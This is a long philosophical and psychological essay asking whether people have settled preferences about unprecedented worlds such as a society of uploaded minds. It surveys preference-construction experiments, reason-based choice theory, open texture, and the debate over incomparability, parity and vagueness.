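# Whether People Have Preferences About Radically New Worlds

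## What it would mean to have a preference about an unprecedented world

Uploading means scanning a person's brain and running its workings on a computer. It remains hypothetical for humans, and a society made up only of uploaded minds would be unlike any on record. People can say within seconds whether such a society would be better than the present one, even if they have never considered the question. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether people who answer this way are expressing an evaluation they already held or forming one in response to the question.

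People will answer questions on which they cannot have had a view. Around 1980 George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked survey respondents whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had invented. A third of them took a firm position, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati notice about a magazine story on polling. Bishop called their replies "pseudo-opinions". *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) likewise found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policy issues that do not exist. An uploaded society differs from a fictitious statute, since a questioner can describe it and the respondent can think about the description. But the surveys show that we can't infer that someone had a view just because she answered.

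### Answers, dispositions and rankings

A preference ranks one option above, below or level with another. Here the options are world states, meaning ways the whole world could be, described in as much detail as the comparison needs. A world state is radically new if it lacks something present in all human experience so far, such as death, scarcity or one body per mind. "A world of uploads" is too incomplete to specify a world state, because it leaves out who runs the computers, whether people may keep their biological bodies, and whether an upload can end its own life. Two people asked whether they would prefer a world of uploads may give opposite answers only because they assumed different details.

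A person has a defined preference if there is a fact about how they rank the options before anyone asks. Neither a single answer nor a standing tendency to give that answer guarantees that the person has ranked any world states. One of Bishop's respondents might have distrusted the federal government so thoroughly that they would have said "repeal it" every time they were asked for years, without having evaluated the act, which did not exist. A person can also rank two worlds and keep misreporting the ranking, out of politeness or because the question is confusing.

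### The three umpires

Much of social science assumes that people have defined preferences. The preface to the essay collection *The Construction of Preference* (2006) describes the usual view that people choosing an ice cream or a political candidate consult an "internal preference menu" and act on what they find.

Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler set out the alternatives in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires. *The Construction of Preference*, an article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, opens by quoting it. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist in the way body temperature does, and people perceive and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The second calls them as they are. On this view, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, people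 commonly form their values during elicitation, which is any procedure for getting a person to state or reveal a preference. Tversky and Thaler thought the experimental evidence fitted the third view best. The first two views differ on whether people can be wrong about their values, but the more important difference is that both treat values as existing before elicitation, while the third commonly does not.

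The evidence is largely that the preferences people express change with how an experimenter describes the options or asks about them, which Slovic calls a failure of invariance. This should not happen if people are simply reporting a ranking. Patients agree to a procedure far more readily when told that 90% of those who undergo it are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead. People can also rank two gambles one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. Slovic concluded that people do not read their preferences off a "master list" when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A society of uploads is less familiar than any of these, so his conclusion ought to apply to it at least as strongly, though that is an extrapolation from experiments on much smaller choices.

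It also depends on what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences* (Warren, McGraw and Van Boven, 2011), a review of this research, distinguishes two senses. In the first, a preference is constructed if it changes with context. The review argues that context affects nearly every part of judgment and choice, so all preferences are constructed in this sense, and the label does not distinguish preferences about uploading from preferences about breakfast. In the second, a preference is constructed to the extent that the person calculates it at the time of choice, which depends on their goals, cognitive limits and experience.

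The last umpire's claim goes further than either of these. Most people have to work out 17 times 24 when asked, but the answer was 408 before they began. Similarly, someone with firm views about suffering, freedom and friendship might work out a ranking of the uploaded society without having thought about it before, and that ranking would still count as a defined preference. The term "constructed preference" is best kept for cases where there was no answer to work out, because the person forms the preference while being asked, from whatever cues the question and setting supply.

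### Why an unstable answer proves little

Someone who sides with the first umpire can argue that survey answers vary because surveys measure preferences poorly. The preferences themselves may be steady, just as a faulty thermometer can give different readings of the same fever.

There is a more interesting possibility, which the economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List have worked out formally. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010) they propose that a person ranks alternatives by their properties, and attends to only some of those properties at any moment. The alternatives can be anything from bundles of goods to possible worlds. Call the set of properties that the person currently attends to *M*. Beneath the changing preferences lies a stable "weighing relation", written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties against each other. The person then prefers *x* to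 *y*, or is indifferent between them, exactly when

{properties in *M* that *x* has} ≥ {properties in *M* that *y* has}.

In their example, someone choosing a cake weighs sweet and healthy together above healthy alone, healthy alone above sweet alone, and sweet alone above neither. This person prefers a healthy cake that is not sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one when considering both properties, but prefers the sweet one when considering only sweetness. The preference reverses even though the weighing relation stays the same. Similarly, someone asked about uploading may favour it while thinking of disease, then oppose it once the conversation turns to bodies.

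This could be used to excuse any inconsistency. Dietrich and List answer that the model excludes some patterns of preference once it includes a hypothesis about which properties people attend to and when. One of their axioms provides a test. If an interviewer draws attention to a feature that neither of two worlds has, and the respondent still considers everything they considered before, their ranking of the two worlds must not change. If it does, the respondent is not applying a single weighing relation.

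Framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by describing the same options differently, are harder for the model to explain. "90% alive" and "10% dead" describe the same outcome, so they can supply different properties only if we distinguish properties more finely than the facts do, for instance by their wording. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, makes the general objection that explaining framing effects would require such fine distinctions, and that an outcome may then no longer determine a list of properties, even if we know which ones the person attends to. Dietrich and List do allow differently worded properties to count as distinct. The difficulty seems worse for radically new states than for surgery, because people know of such states only through descriptions.

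### How a preference could reach a new state

If a person had preferences only about whole options, a new option would have no place in their ranking. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) makes this complaint against classical choice theory, which can predict choices only among options that the person's preference relation already ranks. Preferences about properties avoid this problem because properties can recur in new combinations. Nobody has lived in an uploaded society, but people have experienced friendship, boredom, pain and dependence on machines that somebody else owns. A person who cares about these things already has some basis for ranking a world that contains them in unfamiliar proportions.

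Whether the materials suffice depends partly on whether the weighing relation is separable, meaning that how it ranks one set of properties against another never depends on which further properties are present. In symbols, *S*₁ ≥ *S*₂ if and only if *S*₁ ∪ *T* ≥ *S*₂ ∪ *T*, for any further properties *T* that are consistent with both. If someone's weighing relation is separable, their preference for achievement over comfort carries over from a world with death to a world without it. It may not carry over if achievement matters to them partly because time is short. Dietrich and List decline to assume separability in general. That seems right, because the assumption would imply that removing death or scarcity leaves the relative worth of everything else unchanged. The weighing relation also doesn't have to rank every combination of properties, and where it has a gap, the person's preferences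 can have one too.

A new world may also change what people pay attention to. Dietrich and List describe three methods of predicting choices in new settings: cautious, semi-courageous and courageous. The cautious method makes predictions only when the new setting offers the same bundles of properties as one already observed. The courageous method requires only that the options look the same to the person as in some observed setting, and that the features of the setting that influence the person's attention match an observed case. Its predictions are accurate if no other feature of the new setting affects attention. Dietrich and List use luxury goods to illustrate how this can fail. An observer who has never seen someone choose where luxuries were on offer cannot tell from the record how luxuries would affect that person's motives. Similarly, all the choices on record come from people who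 expected to die, so we cannot tell from them what difference removing that expectation would make.

A person's past choices can fail to show which property they cared about. Schwarz imagines someone who picks coffee over peppermint tea for the taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup mattered would predict the same choice, and he finds no informative account in Dietrich and List of what makes one property rather than the other the basis for it. With drinks, somebody can swap the cups to find out. But so far, staying alive has always meant that both a person's experience and their body continue. Uploading would separate the two, and it is not obvious that everyone who wants to stay alive already has a view about which one they wanted.

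### When the words give no verdict

People often express their values in words, and those words may not extend to the new case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of "open texture" for this in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or that could come back from death in circumstances where normal cats could not. Nothing that English speakers have said or done so far determines whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

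Simon Blackburn's example of motherhood, which Shapiro and Roberts also discuss, is closer to uploading. People could once assume that the same woman produced the ovum, carried the foetus and, adoption aside, reared the child. Technology can divide these roles among three women, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which is the real mother. This differs from the ordinary vagueness of "tall" or "heap", where speakers know roughly where the trouble lies and can stipulate a boundary, such as 1.835 metres for a tall man. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) treats as central a passage in which Waismann calls open texture "something like possibility of vagueness". We can't draw all the boundaries in advance because we can't foresee every case.

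Followers of Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke dispute this diagnosis. They hold that a word like "gold" refers to whatever shares gold's underlying nature, so science can discover whether an odd case counts. That helps with "alive" or "the same person" only if those terms also correspond to an underlying nature. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. This matters here because being unable to tell whether an upload has survived is different from there being no fact about it.

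Speakers can easily repair a word by deciding the new cases by convention, letting the word take on several senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". But repairing a word does not determine what anyone prefers. If a community agrees to say that uploads are "alive", a person who wanted everyone to stay alive still has to work out whether being uploaded is what they wanted. Someone may also have a clear preference about a surrogacy arrangement without any opinion on who the mother is, because open texture leaves a preference unsettled only when the preference depends on the word.

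### Rewording, information and starting points

The question matters in practice because people may have to judge plans, proposed or carried out by AI systems, whose results lie outside human experience. If people have defined preferences about those results, the task is to find them without distortion, perhaps by working out what people would want if they knew more, as in proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition. If they have no such preferences, whoever words the question partly determines the answer they give.

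No single test separates the two situations, but changing the question can help, and the simplest change is to reword it. A person might welcome a world "without death" but reject one in which "no life is ever complete", even when it is clear that both phrases describe the same state. Such a reversal suggests that the answer depended largely on the wording.

Another test is to give the person more information. A changed answer doesn't by itself show that they lacked a preference, since the first answer may have rested on a mistaken picture of the uploaded society. Stronger evidence would be answers that never settle, or that settle differently depending on which facts the person hears first. Settled answers aren't conclusive either, because the respondent who always says "repeal it" would pass this test.

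People also often favour an option because it is how things already are, a tendency known as status quo bias. To check for this, one can ask someone who rejects the uploaded society to imagine having always lived in it, and to say whether they would leave for a world of biological bodies, ageing and death. Leaving might mean losing friends or a familiar way of life, which are real reasons to stay. But if the person would stay in either world even without such losses, their two answers do not rank one world above the other.

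## Four reasons a comparison may have no settled answer

Suppose someone reads a full description of an uploaded society, thinks about it for a month, and still can't say whether they would prefer it to the present world. They may have a ranking they haven't discovered, or they may have no ranking. Philosophers explain how a ranking could be missing in three ways: vagueness, incomparability and parity.

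Most of this work asks which of two things is better, rather than which one someone prefers. The arguments carry over fairly well to preferences if we read "better" as "better by this person's own standards". We also have to say in what respect we are comparing the two things. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this respect the "covering consideration", and allows that it may just be a list of everything relevant. Someone might rank an uploaded society above the present one as a place to live and below it as a place to bring up children. If the question doesn't specify the respect, they may hesitate because the question is unclear.

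### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

Sometimes a person has a ranking but doesn't know what it is, and more facts or more time could cure that ignorance. A commuter who wants the quicker of two routes to work may not know which it is, but one still ranks higher, and timing both would show which. Similarly, a person who cares only about how much suffering a world contains may have a ranking of the uploaded society and the present one without being able to work it out, because nobody can add up the suffering of billions of people in their head.

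Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary. The philosopher John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but for some colours in between there is no definite answer. Future worlds can raise the same problem for someone who wants as many humans as possible to exist. One world might have five billion people with ordinary brains, and another six billion who have replaced half of their brains with electronics. If it is borderline whether the six billion are human, it is also borderline which world this person should rank higher.

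Two options are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is money and time with one's spouse. Similarly, a parent might be asked how many extra centuries of life would make up for a world in which nobody raises children. They may feel that a number is the wrong kind of answer, which differs from feeling that every number is too small.

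Chang proposes that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation called parity. Someone comparing the tastes of a pungent coffee and a fragrant tea may judge them this way. They might feel the same about a world of eighty-year lives in close families and a world of thousand-year lives spent exploring. Unless ignorance is the reason the comparison is unsettled, learning more about the two worlds may not produce a ranking.

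### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument is meant to rule out the obvious explanation for why neither of two options seems better, which is that they are equally good. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974, in terms of preference and indifference. Let A be an uploaded society, B the present world, and A+ the same society as A with one more public holiday each year.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
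2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other. If A and B were equally good, the extra holiday would make A+ better than B. Chang illustrates the argument with careers in law and philosophy. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the career in philosophy.

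To conclude that A and B are incomparable, we also have to assume that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two things can compare. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis, and rejects it. A person's hesitation also doesn't establish that the argument's first and third premises are true, because the person may only be unsure. If they rank A and B but can't tell what their ranking is, an extra holiday won't help them work it out, so they will hesitate over A+ as well.

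Chang replies that people sometimes know all they need to. Someone who has tasted the coffee and the tea has authority over which tastes better to them, and it would be odd to insist the true answer is hidden from them. She also imagines an appointments committee that studies the work of two philosophers at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for that conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one candidate is ahead.

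Neither example settles the matter for an uploaded society. The drinker has tasted both drinks, but nobody has lived as an upload, so a person who hesitates may not know whether they would like it. But Chang has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular judgment. A legal career that pays badly enough is worse than the philosophical one, and raising its salary a dollar at a time eventually makes it better. If a single dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two can't be equal at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and a single dollar would separate a worse career from a better one.

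Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, object that this style of argument would also rule out ordinary claims that two things are equally good. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to reply that they can't be equal, since teaching one more class would have improved one CV without obviously putting it ahead. Dorr and colleagues suggest that people often use "equally good" loosely, or by a coarse standard, and that mentioning a tiny improvement prompts a switch to a finer one. If so, each premise seems true when it is considered, but no single standard makes them all true. The same could happen with the public holiday, since few people compare whole societies that precisely.

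### Refusing to compare

Raz took the small-improvement pattern as the mark of incomparability, and he had another reason for thinking that some things can't be compared. Andersson and Herlitz explain that, in his view, part of being in certain relationships is refusing to treat them as exchangeable. Someone willing to consider how much money would make up for losing time with a spouse has already, to some extent, stopped treating the marriage as a marriage. If Raz is right, the missing comparison is part of what the person values, and we shouldn't expect reflection to supply it.

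This could explain why some people reject questions about trading childhood or mortality for other goods, instead of answering "no". It isn't conclusive, though, because someone who would turn down any sum of money might rank the marriage above every sum and refuse to discuss it because the discussion would be insulting.

### Chang's chaining argument

Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument leaves some options unranked, but denies that they must be incomparable. Suppose that Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and that they are not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, beginning with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect and otherwise the same. The series ends with a very bad sculptor whom she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang then relies on the principle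 that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. Mozart must therefore be comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and with the next one, and so on up to Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

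She restricts the principle to cases in which a person can balance one consideration against another. Suppose we refuse to weigh one person's welfare against another's, and call a state better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Then a state in which two people have welfare levels of (10, 9) can't be compared with one in which they have (9, 10). Raising the 9 in the second state to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than the first state, so here a small change does make the two states comparable.

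Small changes can also add up to a change in kind. In one of Chang's examples, a salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, and at some point the career puts the person in the upper class, which is a new consideration. She thinks some chains avoid this problem, and she needs only one. But the problem seems serious for radically new states. Lengthening human lives a year at a time leads to very long lives, but it's not obvious that any number of such steps leads to a life without death.

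The argument also resembles the sorites, or heap, puzzle, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing them all leaves no heap. Chang doubts that "comparable" is vague in this way, because two things either can be compared or can't. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the chaining argument trades on the vagueness of "is comparable with". If he is right, somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo the sculptors stop being definitely comparable with Mozart, and the chain doesn't establish a fourth relation.

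### Broome's argument that the gap is vagueness

Broome agrees that people face choices in which neither option is definitely better and the two are not definitely equal, but he argues that this is only vagueness. His original argument relied on what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to "better", it holds that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The idea is that Y's higher standing should be enough to make it better.

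Imagine comparing the present world with a range of uploaded societies, from dreadful to wonderful. The dreadful ones are definitely worse and the wonderful ones definitely better. Suppose that those in the middle are definitely not better, worse or equal. Because "better" is vague, there should be borderline societies between the middle and the top. The present world is definitely not better than these societies, but it is unsettled whether they are better than the present world. The collapsing principle implies that they are definitely better, which contradicts their being borderline. So if the principle is true and "better" is vague, no societies in the range can be definitely incomparable or on a par with the present world.

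Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, calls the principle "either false or empty" and gives a counterexample that persuaded Broome. Elson prefers large countries to others as holiday destinations and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large.

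Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, defends the principle against the charge of contradiction but still finds it implausible. Broome now concedes that it is not always true, though he regards Elson's preference as highly contrived. Dorr and colleagues give a less contrived example: workers are soldering a crown onto a bronze statue, and it is unsettled whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, so by the collapsing principle the statue is already definitely heavier than the original bronze. Broome might answer that the vagueness here lies in what counts as the statue, not in "heavier". Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, challenges the wider claim with a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist.

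Broome also argues that vagueness can explain why an uploaded society seems to come gradually closer to being better than the present world as we improve it step by step through the unsettled region. As the society improves, it counts as better than the present world on more and more sharpenings, which are ways of making "better" precise. If every society in the region were simply incomparable with the present world, they would all stand in the same relation to it, so none would be closer to being better than it.

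His other reason concerns a student whom Jean-Paul Sartre described, torn between caring for his mother in occupied France and joining the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain one day and accepts a more dangerous one the next. If staying is incomparable with both journeys, neither choice seems wrong, yet he ends up with a journey definitely worse than the one he turned down. If the comparison is vague, then however we make it precise, one of his two choices was wrong, although there may be no fact about which. This seems to be an advantage of treating the comparison as vague, but not a decisive one, since Broome himself once held that the student does nothing wrong.

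### Could everything be comparable?

Dorr and colleagues go further and argue that all comparisons obey a principle they call Comparability. Roughly, if two things can each be assessed for some quality, either one has more of it or they have it equally. Part of their evidence is that people who hear "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" infer that Kyle's is better. That inference would be a mistake if the papers could be incomparable.

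They also appeal to a principle called Strong Monotonicity: if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose one career as a clarinettist is just good enough to count as good, and another that pays $10 less just fails to. If incomparability is common, there should be some legal career that is incomparable with both. If that legal career is good, it is better than the clarinettist's career that isn't good. If it isn't good, the good clarinettist's career is better than it. Either way, the legal career is comparable with one of them.

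A defender of incomparability could say that two things are never incomparable when one is good and the other is not. But the same reasoning applies to "very good" and "one of the best", so the defender would need a great many such exceptions. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparability. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability and concede that opponents may treat those conclusions as reasons to reject it.

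Even if the uploaded society and the present one are comparable, that wouldn't give our undecided person an answer. Dorr and colleagues think that when two things seem impossible to compare, the comparison is actually vague. On their view, the uploaded society is better than the present one, worse, or equally good, but there may be no definite truth about which.

### Telling the four apart

The best way to test whether ignorance explains someone's hesitation is to give them more information. If they can't rank an uploaded society until they learn who owns the computers, and then rank it firmly, ignorance is a good explanation of their earlier hesitation. The test is less useful when the hesitation continues, because the missing fact may be one that nobody can supply, such as what being an upload would feel like.

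Small improvements mainly show whether someone regarded the options as equal. If one extra public holiday makes them choose the uploaded society, they probably saw the two worlds as equal or very nearly so. If it doesn't, all four explanations remain possible. Larger changes are more informative. Someone who can't rank the two worlds but readily says that a much worse uploaded society would be inferior can at least weigh the considerations against each other, which is evidence against a complete refusal to compare. But even a huge improvement might not produce a ranking. According to *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments*, an option that combines a good feature with a bad one may be neither positive nor negative overall, nor even fairly neutral. Some people might see a society that had abolished both disease and childhood this way.

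Chang tests for vagueness by asking whether a person would accept a stipulated boundary. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness and we have to call him bald or not bald, we may as well flip a coin. Two people who flip and get different results don't really disagree. But flipping a coin can't settle whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, Chang calls the question that stays open after a stipulation a "resolutional remainder".

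We could apply the test to the person who wants as many humans as possible by proposing a rule that people with half-electronic brains count as human. If they accept the rule as arbitrary and then happily rank the world of six billion higher, vagueness probably caused their difficulty. If they accept it and still can't choose, they cared about something other than the word "human". If we instead proposed a rule that long lives matter more than close families, the person comparing the two would probably object that this is what they were trying to decide.

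Some defenders of vagueness reply that people resist stipulation only because the stakes are high. Chang answers that little depends on which of two very different finger paintings is better, yet a teacher comparing them can find the question just as open after stipulating an answer. Dorr and colleagues defend vagueness better. They point out that the boundary between good careers and the rest is surely vague, yet disagreements about it seem no less substantive than disagreements about which of two careers is better. So if people accept a stipulated boundary, that is fairly good evidence of vagueness, but if they reject one, that isn't equally good evidence against it.

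### Where construction fits in

None of these tests shows whether a person constructed their answer, because construction concerns how they arrived at it, while the four explanations concern how the options compared beforehand. A person who is ignorant of their own ranking may seize on a word in the question and answer at random. Someone facing a vague comparison may choose a cutoff only for that question, and someone facing incomparable worlds may just pick one. When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit to one and so create a new reason to favour it, as the student might commit himself to his mother. She allows that people can also drift into a choice without committing to it.

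Only the person who was ignorant already had a ranking, so only their improvised answer can misreport one. In the other three situations, the improvised answer may become a constructed preference if the person goes on to hold it. An interviewer who asks again a year later could easily mistake it for a preference the person had all along.

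## Pricing unfamiliar goods in the laboratory

Experimenters can ask people to evaluate the same real gamble, bottle of wine or unpleasant noise in two different ways and see whether the answers agree, though they cannot offer samples of an uploaded society.

### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

Slovic and his fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein suspected that people weigh the features of a bet differently when choosing and when naming a price. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), found that people who had chosen the safer of two bets often bid more for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment at the Four Queens Casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and players staked their own money. One pair of bets was:

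- Safer bet: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Slovic describes an experiment in which players chose one bet from each of several pairs. They later saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. One pair consisted of a safer bet and a long shot, both worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

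The players had nothing to gain by exaggerating their prices. After a player named a price, the dealer spun a roulette wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the dealer bought the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the player had to play the bet. The player's price therefore affected whether the dealer bought the bet, but not how much the dealer paid. The stakes were small, since most games used five-cent chips, but not all the players were novices. Seven of the 44 people who finished a game worked as dealers in Las Vegas.

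Across the ten pairs of favourable bets, players who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. The opposite reversal happened only 10% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people setting a price start from the amount they could win or lose and don't adjust it enough for the odds. They also used bets that lose money on average, which players could pay to avoid. Players who had chosen the long shot from one of these pairs would usually pay more to avoid it than to avoid the other bet. They wouldn't be expected to do this if they had asked high prices for the favourable long shots simply because they enjoyed long shots and wanted to keep them.

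### Where the inconsistency lies

A kitchen scale and a pan balance should agree about which of two apples is heavier. Procedure invariance is the corresponding principle for preferences: which option a person prefers should not depend on the method of elicitation. To see how a reversal bears on it, call the safer bet P and the long shot L, and call the person's prices for them c(P) and c(L). If the price a person names for a bet is worth exactly as much to them as the bet itself, a reversal commits them to

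c(P) ~ P ≻ L ~ c(L) ≻ c(P),

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and ~ means "is level with". The chain ends where it began, so the person's preferences run in a circle, which economists call intransitivity. The alternative is that procedure invariance fails, and the prices people name are not worth the same to them as the bets.

Someone who prefers a safer bet to a long shot, but puts a higher price on the long shot, can lose money without playing either bet if they stick to those answers. Suppose they price the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter could sell them the long shot for 12, let them swap it for the safer bet, and then buy that back for 8, leaving them 4 chips poorer.

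The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that this threatened the theory that people choose whatever they most prefer. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible objections, including that participants behave oddly because the experimenters are psychologists. The reversals persisted even when Grether and Plott offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the questions and had economists run the sessions.

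In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether reversals violated transitivity or procedure invariance. They chose an amount of cash between a person's prices for the two bets, then had the person choose between the cash and each bet. Preferences were intransitive if someone chose the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over the cash, and the cash over the safer bet. Someone who chose the cash over the long shot had overpriced the long shot, because their price for it was higher than the cash amount. About 10% of the reversals were intransitive, and 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

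There is some evidence that prices distort people's real ranking of the options. Slovic and two colleagues found that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass, which suggests that people overweight money prizes when they have to answer in money. But as Slovic points out, "overpricing" only means that the price is high compared with the choice, so the choices could be the distorted answers instead.

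People may also have real but imprecise values. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people take longer over choices they later reverse. They explain this by a combination of imprecise preferences and overpricing. Collins and James (2015) also attribute reversals partly to noise in people's choices and partly to the form their answers must take. On these accounts, a reversal may show that the person's evaluation was too imprecise to separate two similar bets, but it doesn't show that they had no evaluation.

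### Goods without a market

Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath found an even larger gap between methods when the question concerned human lives. They told people that traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year in Israel, and described two safety programmes. Program X would cut deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and Program Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people chose X.

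Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. For example, someone who writes that X should cost $40 million apparently prefers Y when X costs $55 million. Only 4% of the preferences inferred this way favoured X. The extra lives that X saves cost about $600,000 each, so most people accepted that price when choosing but rejected it when filling in a number. Tversky and his colleagues think that a choice lets people go by whatever matters most, here saving lives, which is easy to justify, whereas filling in the missing number makes them decide how much money the lives are worth.

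Julie Irwin, Slovic and two colleagues produced a similar reversal by asking people about cleaner air and a better computer. In 41% of cases, people chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer. People may have chosen clean air because it seemed nobler, while the market prices of computers may have influenced their valuations.

This is awkward for contingent valuation, in which economists price things that nobody buys, such as a wetland or a cleaner river, by asking people what they would pay in a hypothetical market. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) cites a study in which people were willing to pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. But when the same person values both a small and a large improvement, they usually offer noticeably more for the large one. People seem to know that the larger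 improvement is worth more, but not how much either improvement is worth.

Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that survey designers should think of themselves as architects rather than archaeologists, and help people build "a defensible expression of value". They recommended splitting a complicated good into its aspects, asking people to weigh each one, and combining the results. That seems a sensible way to make a public decision. But such a survey would not tell us what anyone thought of a wetland, or an uploaded society, before the interview.

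### Coherent arbitrariness

Experiments by Ariely and colleagues suggest why people with no fixed valuation can look as if they have one. In one, 55 business students were shown six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

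Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single price. A student might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to $25 for the ordinary bottle, she has to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. An observer who saw only her later answers would find them orderly and might conclude that she had known her valuations all along.

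The students may not have known what the products were like or what they cost in shops, so Ariely and colleagues ran further experiments with an irritating noise, which people could hear before pricing it. They first asked some people whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The 50-cent group then demanded about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for the 10-cent group. Both groups demanded more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds of listening and pricing.

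In one experiment, however, although people with high social security numbers demanded more money to hear the noise, they ranked it no higher than other people did against annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. This suggests that people had a fairly stable sense of how unpleasant the noise was, but not of how to express that in dollars. Starting figures also influenced choices that didn't involve money. People who had first considered one minute of noise as an alternative to drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar later put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes put up with 162 seconds.

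### The poetry reading

A starting figure could change how much people value an experience without changing whether they want it. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) tested whether a question could change whether people want an experience. They told students at Berkeley that their professor would read poems from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. They then told all the students that the reading was free. Of those who had considered paying, 35% wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those who had considered being paid.

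The students could reasonably have treated the question as a clue to the reading's quality, since people don't usually have to be paid to attend something enjoyable. In a later experiment at MIT, the professor therefore read a sample aloud first. Both questions appeared on the same sheet, and the last digit of each student's social security number determined which one they answered. Students could see that the assignment was arbitrary, so they had no reason to infer anything from it about the quality of the reading. The two groups still differed, 49% to 9%.

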